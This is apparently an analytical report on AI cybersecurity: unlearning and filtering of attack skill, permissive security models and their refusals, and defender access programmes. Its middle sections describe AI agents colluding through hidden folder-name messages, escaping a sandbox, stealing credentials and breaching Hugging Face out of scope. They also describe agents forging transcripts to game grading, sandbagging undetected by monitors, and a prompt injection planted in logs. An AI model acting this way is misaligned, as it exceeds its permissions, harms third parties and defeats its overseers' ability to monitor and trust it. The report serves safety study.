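Li and colleagues wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Guessing would score 25% in each of the three subjects. They then applied RMU, a method for removing such knowledge from a model, to Zephyr-7B, a small open model.

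| Questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Attacks on computers | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% | 57.1% |

In both dangerous subjects, the model lost a little over four fifths of its advantage over random guessing, so facts about attacks were about as easy to remove as facts about pathogens. The general average hides a large drop on MMLU's ordinary questions about computer security and virology, which cover things a junior defender or a medical student would need to know.

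*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering with a cleaner design. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied mainly how they filtered text related to biological threats from the training data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about these threats and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which matters a good deal for security work.

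Later results vary in size. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of about a third of the model's lead over guessing. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, reported much stronger results using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Filtering individual tokens did less damage to neighbouring subjects than filtering whole documents, and the method worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

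These experiments mostly measured what a model knows. There is much less evidence on removing a model's ability to carry out exploitation, which involves many steps and trying things on a computer.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best evidence comes from Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October 2026 model as Kimi K3, released in July, with substantially more computation spent on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, discusses the announcement's security section. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both for the released model and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

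Moonshot then used an internal test to compare the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to run code of its own choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports 33% for Kimi K3.

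| | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro without removal | K3.1 Pro as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit tasks solved within three attempts | 33% | 90.5% | 81.0% |
| Success per attempt, if attempts are independent | 13% | 54% | 43% |

The removal reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

Allowing three attempts hides some of the loss, because a weaker model gets more chances to succeed. The second row of the table estimates the success rate of a single attempt, and by that measure the removal took away somewhat more than a quarter of the gain. An attacker can also try a fourth time. If attempts were independent, as the estimate assumes, this would raise the released model's success rate to about 89%, almost the same as the unfiltered model's rate after three attempts. Real attempts are less independent, so the fourth would help somewhat less.

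The 9.5-point drop may also be partly due to chance. All three percentages match a test of just 21 tasks, with 19, 17 and 7 solved. Larger tests could produce the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal.

The effect may be small partly because Moonshot filtered at a late stage of training. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Leaving security material out of later training limits further gains in that skill but doesn't remove what the model already had. The coding exercises that Moonshot kept probably explain much of the rest, since they also teach a model to read unfamiliar code, run it and correct its own mistakes.

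Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets that standard because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The limit therefore rises as those models improve. As Maier points out, 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download, and outsiders can't check the test used to compare it with closed models.

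CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench. Outsiders could in principle run the released K3.1 Pro on the same benchmark to see how much skill the new generation added, but only Moonshot can test the unfiltered version.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, dealt with the same problem by holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay gives defenders a little time but doesn't reduce the model's attack skill.

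### What happened to Kimi's defensive skill

Kimi's defensive scores rose a lot. The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines three benchmarks of how well models find and fix vulnerabilities. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi's score on the index rose from 41% to 64% between the two models. On the firm's version of CyberGym, it rose from 58% to 95%.

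Neither figure shows how much the removal lowered performance, because there is no matching score for the unfiltered version. The loss on that version of CyberGym was at most five points, because a perfect score would be only five points above the released model's. The loss on the Cyber Index could have been much larger.

A comparison with another open model suggests that attack skill may have declined more than defensive skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat an October build of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Cyber Index, 64% to 57%. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* has models attack 100 practice websites and web services without seeing their source code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better on that test, solving 21 to Kimi's 12.

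A successful removal would produce that pattern, but there are other explanations. A gap of nine in a hundred could be chance, and the two tests may have used different builds of the DeepSeek model. Kimi may also be better when given source code because it was trained so much on coding. BB Arena sells training data for AI security, so it has an interest in showing that models still have a lot to learn.

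To find out whether the removal was selective, Moonshot would have to test both versions of its model on patching, log searches and incident response as well as exploitation. The removal would be selective if the exploitation score fell by ten points and the patching score by one, but if both fell by ten, the model would be slightly worse at security in general.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried something similar with a closed model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the April 2026 announcement, it wrote that it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than other abilities. The company had just restricted Claude Mythos Preview and wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model first.

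The model's other abilities did not visibly decline. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6, and also improved in biology.

The effect on security skill is harder to see. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.3% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as less capable than Mythos in general, so it would be expected to score lower anyway, and the ten-point gap can't be attributed to the experiment. Measuring the reduction would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the intervention, the kind of comparison Moonshot made.

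The best sign that Opus 4.7 kept its defensive skill is its result on SuperIntel's code-review test. It found more of the flawed functions than all but one of the other frontier models, and its false-positive rate was within their range. Finding flaws also helps attackers, so the result may equally mean that the model's attack skill was only slightly reduced.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk security requests, which may be why some defenders found it less helpful than its predecessor.

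### Why a skill is harder to remove than a fact

The facts needed to make a particular pathogen more dangerous appear in a fairly small number of specialised documents. A model that was not trained on them can't work those facts out from unrelated text, so filtering most of these documents out of the training data removes most of the knowledge.

Writing an exploit for Tidegate, the invented pump program, draws on very different material. The model needs to know how C copies data, where a program keeps its variables, and how to use a debugger, all of which it can learn from programming textbooks and millions of ordinary bug fixes. If a developer deleted every article with "exploit" in the title, the model would still learn from a routine bug fix that an unchecked length lets a message overwrite neighbouring memory. If the developer removed the textbooks and bug fixes too, the model couldn't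 write the patch.

Attack skill is even harder to remove from a model that can run code. The model gets immediate feedback on whether a program crashes, so it can discover by trial and error what the missing articles would have explained. Moonshot's unfiltered and released versions both had the source code and could try again after a failure, and the released version still solved four tasks in five.

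O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and this weakness is also worse in security. Someone who wants help with forbidden biology from such a model has to find the dangerous documents first. In security, the most useful document is the target's own code, which defenders routinely supply.

Some attack knowledge consists of facts, such as the details of a published flaw or the quirks of a particular protection. Removing these facts should slow a model down on unfamiliar systems. The slowdown would probably be greatest for a small model that can't search the web, and least for a frontier model in a good harness that can look the facts up.

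### Narrowing across fields

A developer can narrow a model within security or across fields. Narrowing within security means removing attack skill while keeping defensive skill, as Moonshot and Anthropic attempted. Narrowing across fields means keeping all security skills, including attack, while removing dangerous knowledge of other subjects such as biology. *Asymmetry by Design* proposed providing cyber tools to serve the second purpose.

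There is better evidence for the second kind of removal, which takes pathogen knowledge out of a security model. Security and pathogen research share little beyond general reasoning, so a model can lose most of its ability in one and keep its ability in the other. Filtering brought models close to guessing on biological threats with no visible loss elsewhere, while the closest equivalent for exploitation left the released model at 81%. Defenders would also lose little, because someone who checks a laboratory's software for flaws needs to understand its file formats but doesn't need to know how to grow pathogens.

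Such a model could still help someone attack computers, but the developer would have ruled out one kind of disaster and could focus its vetting on preventing such attacks. That might justify giving the model to more defenders than would get the full general model, although the security risk alone may be high enough to limit access to a few.

No developer appears to have deliberately removed knowledge of other fields from a released security version of a model. The changes that OpenAI and Google describe add security skill, relax refusals or strengthen a model's respect for its authorised scope. Foundation-Sec-8B lost a little general knowledge, but only as a side effect of its training.

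Cost is a likely reason. Filtering, the most thorough method, works best from the start of pretraining, so a developer would have to train a second frontier model from scratch for its security customers. Unlearning could start from the developer's existing model and would be far cheaper, but it is less reliable.

Another objection is that this kind of removal doesn't require a separate security model. If removing dangerous biology knowledge does so little harm to a model's other abilities, a developer could remove it from its general model and give everyone the safer version. A separate security model would then have an advantage only if some other customers, such as vaccine researchers, needed the knowledge that the developer wants to keep from everyone else.

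## What permissive security models agree to do and where they stop

No developer has shown that it can remove a strong model's attack skill without weakening its defensive skill. Developers therefore rely largely on refusals to control what a capable model does for each user, and they relax those refusals for vetted defenders. A permissive model gives more help to anyone with bad intentions who gets past the vetting. It may also do damage while working for an honest user, by attacking something the user never asked it to touch.

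### Two layers of refusal

A request to a commercial model can fail in two places. A classifier, a separate program that scans the conversation for dangerous content, may block the request before the model sees it. If the request gets through, the model may decline because its developer trained it to refuse such requests.

A developer can switch off the classifier for individual customers. Trained refusals, however, are part of the model's weights, so relaxing them usually takes a second version of the model. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception because OpenAI can make it stricter with flagged users.

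For approved defenders, OpenAI relaxes the two layers separately. At the lower access level, Daybreak Blue, it removes the classifiers from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol still declines some requests that would help an attacker as much as a defender, such as testing a company's live systems for ways in. At the higher level, Daybreak Red, customers get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to decline fewer of these requests.

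Classifiers predictably fail to distinguish defenders from attackers when both submit the same text. Suppose an analyst at a water utility finds a strange message in the logs of Tidegate, the invented pump program, and asks a model what it does. The analyst has to paste in the message, which is an attack, and an attacker who wants help fixing a broken exploit would paste in the same text. A model that reads the whole conversation has more context, including the analyst's explanation, but it can't check whether the explanation is true. Vetting the analyst in advance establishes that they are a defender, which neither the classifier nor the model can confirm from the text.

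### What the models complete

OpenAI's test of advanced security requests covers subjects such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login, and turning an ordinary account into an administrator's.

| Model and access | Classifiers | Trained refusals | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | On | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, defender access | Off | Ordinary | 2.0% |
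| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Relaxed | Relaxed | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Relaxed | Relaxed further | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers from Sol added only half a percentage point, but this doesn't show that they are weak. A request has to get past both layers, so if both would stop the same request, removing one changes nothing. OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol's ordinary classifiers switched on to find out how many of these requests the classifiers can stop alone.

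GPT-5.6-Cyber left 5.0% of requests unanswered, down from 42.7% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Researchers had complained to OpenAI about GPT-5.5-Cyber's persistent refusals. In one published example, a user asks for a complete program that bypasses an operating system's protection of stored login data. Both criminals and security teams hired to simulate attacks might need such a program. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied an approach, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol declined.

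OpenAI chose the test requests from the most sensitive security work, so the 2.0% figure is less alarming than it looks for defenders who have only the lower level of access. The company recommends the same model, with the same access, for code review, malware analysis and incident response. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not whether its answer works.

Suppose a million people use a general model, and one in a thousand of them wants to attack somebody and makes one request like the ones in the test. At Sol's default rate, 15 of those 1,000 people would get what they asked for. If OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to the same million people, 950 of the 1,000 would get it.

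Now suppose OpenAI gives GPT-5.6-Cyber to 10,000 people picked at random. Ten of them are malicious, and nine or ten get help, which is fewer than the 15 who got it from Sol. Having a hundredth as many users more than offsets the model being 63 times as willing to help. But applicants are not a random sample, because people who want an attack tool have the most reason to apply or to steal an approved account. If one approved user in 50 were malicious, 190 malicious users would get help. In this example, the security version's safety comes entirely from how many people OpenAI admits and how well it chooses them, because the model's specialisation makes each admitted user a greater risk.

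### A breach that frontier models would not help investigate

Strict refusals also have drawbacks, as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found in July 2026. An AI system had broken in by uploading a malicious dataset that made a company server run code. It then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), another AI system, which sorts the company's security alerts, helped to spot the break-in. The intruder had taken many thousands of actions, so the company wanted to use AI to work out what it had done.

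The log of those actions contained more than 17,000 events. Analysing it meant sending a model large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the intruder used to control the servers. Hugging Face first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial services, but the safeguards blocked the requests.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. Agents using GLM-5.2 built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the team could do this without sending the attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

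Responding to a break-in helps attackers less than most defensive tasks do, but the safeguards blocked it because the material looked like an attack. Refusals based on a request's appearance will often block legitimate users, as some did in Saebo and colleagues' benchmark.

In its first account, Hugging Face blamed the providers' guardrails, which sounds like classifiers blocking requests. Fortune (2026) quotes a later report in which the company says Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". That could mean either that classifiers blocked the requests or that the models themselves declined them. OpenAI's lower level of defender access would probably have been enough to get past classifiers, but if the models themselves declined, the company might have needed a more permissive version.

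OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. But approval after a break-in doesn't help a team while it is responding to one, and Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face has an interest in that lesson because its business is built around open models, and it doesn't say how many requests the safeguards blocked or how much time it lost. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had also been getting high refusal rates from frontier models. The model that solved Hugging Face's problem was a general one with no special security training. It was useful because it answered and because the company could run it locally. A water utility with only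 an old server could not run a model of that size, so a small specialist model might help there.

### Side effects on other refusals

A model trained to accept more security requests may also become easier to manipulate on other subjects. The same weights produce all its refusals, so training that changes some refusals can affect the others.

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 security instructions and answers, covering subjects such as malware and phishing. Many were written to look malicious. The training improved the models' security knowledge, with the best model scoring 92.5% on CyberMetric, but it also made all seven easier to attack. In the sharpest published example, Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. In this type of attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

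That weakness would be serious in a security agent, which regularly reads files and messages that attackers wrote. An intruder could plant an instruction in a log to ignore the next hour of events. General models have become much better at resisting such instructions, though careless security training could undo that progress. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of hidden instructions that failed to mislead the model rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18.

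Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Security material may therefore not be the main cause of the damage in *CyberLLMInstruct*. Some of that damage probably comes from fine-tuning of any kind, and some from training on thousands of examples in which an assistant goes along with a malicious-looking request.

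How the training examples present the work also seems to matter. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers repeated the training with nearly the same code, but had users ask for flawed code for a security class, the effect went away. A developer training a security version of a model would therefore do well to use examples in which the tester has permission and a stated target.

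All of these models are old, and *CyberLLMInstruct* used other developers' finished models. OpenAI and Google control all of their models' training and can mix in examples of requests that a security version should still refuse. This may avoid most of the damage, but outsiders can't tell without test scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it published completion rates for security requests but no equivalent figures for other dangerous subjects, and promised further evaluations later.

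### Who broke into Hugging Face

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses for customers, so that it could measure the models' full skill. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. GPT-5.6-Cyber did not, so the breach involved only general models with reduced refusals.

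The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The agents, which were copies of the models working with tools, could install software only through Artifactory, a program that kept an internal store of packages. OpenAI describes in its technical report how they got from there to Hugging Face:

- On 8 July, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages in the names of folders in Artifactory.
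- By the end of 9 July, an agent had used flaws in Artifactory to reach the public internet.
- On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others.
- On 11 July, agents uploaded specially made datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers first to reveal files and then to run commands.
- By 12 July, less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access across several clusters.

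The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity from an earlier ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that somebody had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI repaired what it had found and restarted its security tests on 7 July.

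OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models, but they relied on the evidence OpenAI gave them. This included about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

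### Why the agents did it

Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible because their flaws can't be turned into exploits. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues say the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. To pass, an agent had to produce a code, called a flag, that proved it had broken into its target. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't trust this shortcut because they believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts to check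 that they had used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never added that check, so the shortcut would have worked.

The agents understood their task. Their transcripts include reasoning in which they recognised that the attack was outside its scope and joined anyway. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by abstatisticalconsulting, quotes the benchmark's instructions, which required the exploit to rely on the specified vulnerability. OpenAI may have used different wording, but it is hard to see how any version would have allowed breaking into another company.

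Relaxed refusals made the attack easier, since a model that declines to write exploits can't use one to escape, but they don't explain why the agents tried to escape. OpenAI traces that to earlier training, which had sometimes rewarded models for getting past a broken or impossible task by probing the systems around it.

OpenAI says that its customers' safeguards would have made a large difference. In experiments after the breach, agents compromised out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often when they ran in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, with its standard instructions. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps, and the ordinary classifiers would have flagged the exploit work as unsafe.

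An approved defender doesn't get all of that protection, because OpenAI removes the classifiers when it gives a defender access to Sol. The standard instructions and the reviewing model remain, but OpenAI "strongly" encourages its security customers to turn on the review and doesn't require it, and some had been running the agent with full access to their machines. The hundredfold reduction is also OpenAI's own preliminary result. If it holds, a general model's harness and instructions do more to keep it within limits than any security training measured so far, except the training behind the newest models.

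### Other models that left their tests

In the same summer, several other tests went wrong. OpenAI (2026) describes two of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute set up three simulated networks and told the models to break in. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which networks were in scope, but not what they could do on the internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Seventeen involved another developer's models, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the two, Sol used an access token that another agent had left in public view, and it also opened accounts with outside companies. In the other, it put a server carrying exploit code on the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and the institute found no sign that it affected anyone. The institute noticed the activity three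 days after the evaluation started on 25 July.

In the other case, the outside security lab Irregular told models to attack a fictional target. It also told them they had no internet access, but they were connected by mistake. The target's invented name matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real website, apparently through a basic flaw. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

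Anthropic has disclosed four similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, but it concluded that being misinformed did not fully excuse the models, because they had seen evidence that their surroundings were real and discounted it.

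The model in Irregular's test seems to have made an honest mistake, which a closed network would have made harmless. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits, and a closed network didn't stop them. The Claude models fall between these two cases because they had the wrong information and used it recklessly.

Smaller violations are common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the AI Security Institute checked sometimes cheated on its security tests. The institute defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to acknowledge it when asked afterwards. Most of these violations were presumably minor, but at those rates a customer who runs a security agent every night would see one or two attempts every two weeks.

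### OpenAI's honeypot test

A honeypot is a decoy that defenders use to attract and watch intruders. OpenAI uses the same idea to test a model's restraint, giving it a security task in an environment that also contains services it could exploit but has no permission to touch. The score is the share of runs in which the model exploits one of them.

GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs, GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07% and its parent, GPT-6 Astra, in none. The rate fell nearly eightyfold from one security version to the next. OpenAI emphasised restraint in training GPT-6 Cyber, but most of the restraint probably came from changes OpenAI made to the whole GPT-6 generation after the Hugging Face breach, since Astra did at least as well. A defender would not have needed the security version to get it.

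A rate of 0.07% means about 70 violations in 100,000 runs like those in the test, compared with 5,510 for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At 0.07%, a company that made 1,000 such runs would have an even chance of at least one violation. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, because most real jobs give a model less opportunity to commit a violation than a honeypot does, but large customers might make far more than 1,000 runs.

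The figure of 70 violations per 100,000 runs is uncertain. It could come from a single violation in about 1,400 runs, which rounds to 0.07%, and the test can't have been much smaller than that. If it was that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 400 per 100,000, and Astra's zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 200. A test that small could not show that GPT-6 Cyber is any less restrained than its parent. It would still show that both commit violations far less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which would have done so in about 77 runs.

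Multiplying a violation rate by the number of runs also assumes that the runs are independent. At Hugging Face, one agent started the message board and hundreds of others used what it had found. Seventy violations scattered over a year give the same average as seventy agents attacking one company on the same day, but a test that runs each agent alone can measure only the scattered violations.

### Whether the models know it is a test

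A model that recognises a honeypot might leave it alone for that reason and behave differently in real use. OpenAI looks for signs of this in the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. It calls reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the run "metagaming". If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming".

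The agents that attacked Hugging Face thought a great deal about how they would be graded. Their plans centred on a scoring program, and they looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Models that think this hard about grading could well notice a decoy.

Reading the chain of thought has also become a weaker check. OpenAI reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Even so, a transcript in which Astra never mentions a test is less reassuring than the same transcript from Sol.

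Shortly after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's system card to explain how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training and to the breach, and which restraint tests it built after training ended. A low score on these later tests is stronger evidence of restraint, since a model can learn to avoid decoys that resemble the ones it trained on. OpenAI also warns in the revised card that having no failures in the restraint tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

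Results from more ordinary work suggest a smaller improvement. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Those flags cover many kinds of behaviour besides breaking into systems, so both results can be right. But the improvement customers see will probably be closer to halving the problem than eliminating it.

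Models don't always become more careful when they suspect a test. The Claude models that broke into real systems believed they were in a simulation, which made them reckless. A model that thinks a honeypot is a harmless exercise might exploit it freely and get a worse score, even if it would be more careful on a real network. It's impossible to tell from the 0.07% alone whether the test makes a model's conduct look better or worse than it would be on a real network.

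OpenAI advises its security customers not to rely on the model's restraint. It tells them to keep the work away from production systems and the open internet, to set permissions that enforce the scope, and to test the closed environment's isolation regularly, which is the measure OpenAI's own test environment most needed in July.

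## How defender-first access programmes work

A permissive model will help almost anyone who has access to it, so its developer has to choose users carefully. Under defender-first access, vetted defenders get a capability before the public does, or instead of the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started such programmes in 2026.

### One applicant's path

Suppose a water utility's security team wants a strong general model to help it understand strange messages in the logs of Tidegate, the fictional pump program. The model's classifiers might block the work because some of the messages are attacks, so the utility applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes those classifiers for approved users.

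An administrator of the utility's Claude account applies online. Anthropic asks for details of the utility and the applicant, a description of their security work, and the utility's own statement that it has the required security controls. Google also runs background checks on an organisation's security history and ethical record, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares this vetting to the checks banks make on their customers. A bank verifies a new customer's identity, learns their normal activity, and watches high-risk customers more closely. Like a bank, an AI developer can verify someone's identity but has to infer their intent.

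The utility needs one of three access tiers, depending on the work it describes. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains that Defense Access is enough for monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. The third tier, Specialized Access, includes the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's original programme. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks. The utility only wants to study its own logs, so it asks for Defense Access.

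Next, the utility has to protect its accounts. By 15 December 2026, Defense Access users must switch to phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys. A phishing-resistant login usually relies on a physical key or a device that checks the web address before it responds, so a fake login page can't collect anything an intruder could reuse. An API key is a long password that programs use to call the model, and it works for anyone who copies it.

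Some blocks remain after approval. In a September letter to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the user's status. If a classifier wrongly stops the utility's permitted work, the team can send Anthropic the details and ask for a review.

Anthropic also requires approved users to let it retain their data, with some exemptions, so it can watch for misuse. This applies even when a customer uses Claude through another company's product. The coding tool Cursor, for example, turns off its privacy mode for these requests, according to its *Cyber Safeguards*. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as specialists accepting closer surveillance in return for fewer filters.

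OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which a classifier checks the model's answer as the model writes it. If the classifier detects a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations, since a persistent attacker is easier to recognise across many requests than in one. But even a thorough review may not show whether the server named in a request belongs to the user.

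If a review confirms misuse, the developer can withdraw access. Developers publish much less about how they remove users than about how they admit them. Users can also lose access through no fault of their own. For example, everyone using Claude Mythos 5 lost access one evening in June.

### How the three programmes grew

OpenAI started first, with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The company's safeguards had been getting in the way of legitimate security work. Under the pilot, verified users would face fewer obstacles, and some researchers could apply by invitation for more permissive models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defenders.

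In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber. By August the programme had become Daybreak, with a Blue tier for general models and a Red tier for security versions. When GPT-6 Cyber arrived in November, OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers and promised it to the rest within weeks (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026). OpenAI also let more organisations and individual researchers test GPT-6 Astra through Blue.

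Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April it launched Project Glasswing with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It gave them and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that it did not plan to release to the public, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using it.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The additions included more power, water and healthcare organisations.

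SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Anthropic began offering a less direct form of access in August, letting customers have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. In October, the company merged Glasswing with its older verification programme for security professionals to create the three tiers. At the end of November, it gave verified US public-sector teams access to Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for sensitive government work.

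Google launched Fairwind in September with more than 650 partners, who got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a light security version, inside the CodeMender harness. Within about a month, Google had also given vetted defenders the general model Gemini 4 Argon without its security guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). The public got Argon on 13 October. On 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger general model, which it offered first to selected defenders and planned to extend through Fairwind. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Google gave no date for a public release.

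| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model type** | General models, including Mythos 5.1 | Blue: general models. Red: security versions | A light security version, plus the general models Argon and Carbon |
| **Who can join** | Individuals (Defense Access only) and organisations | Approved individuals and organisations in both tiers | Mainly governments, critical infrastructure and large technology platforms |
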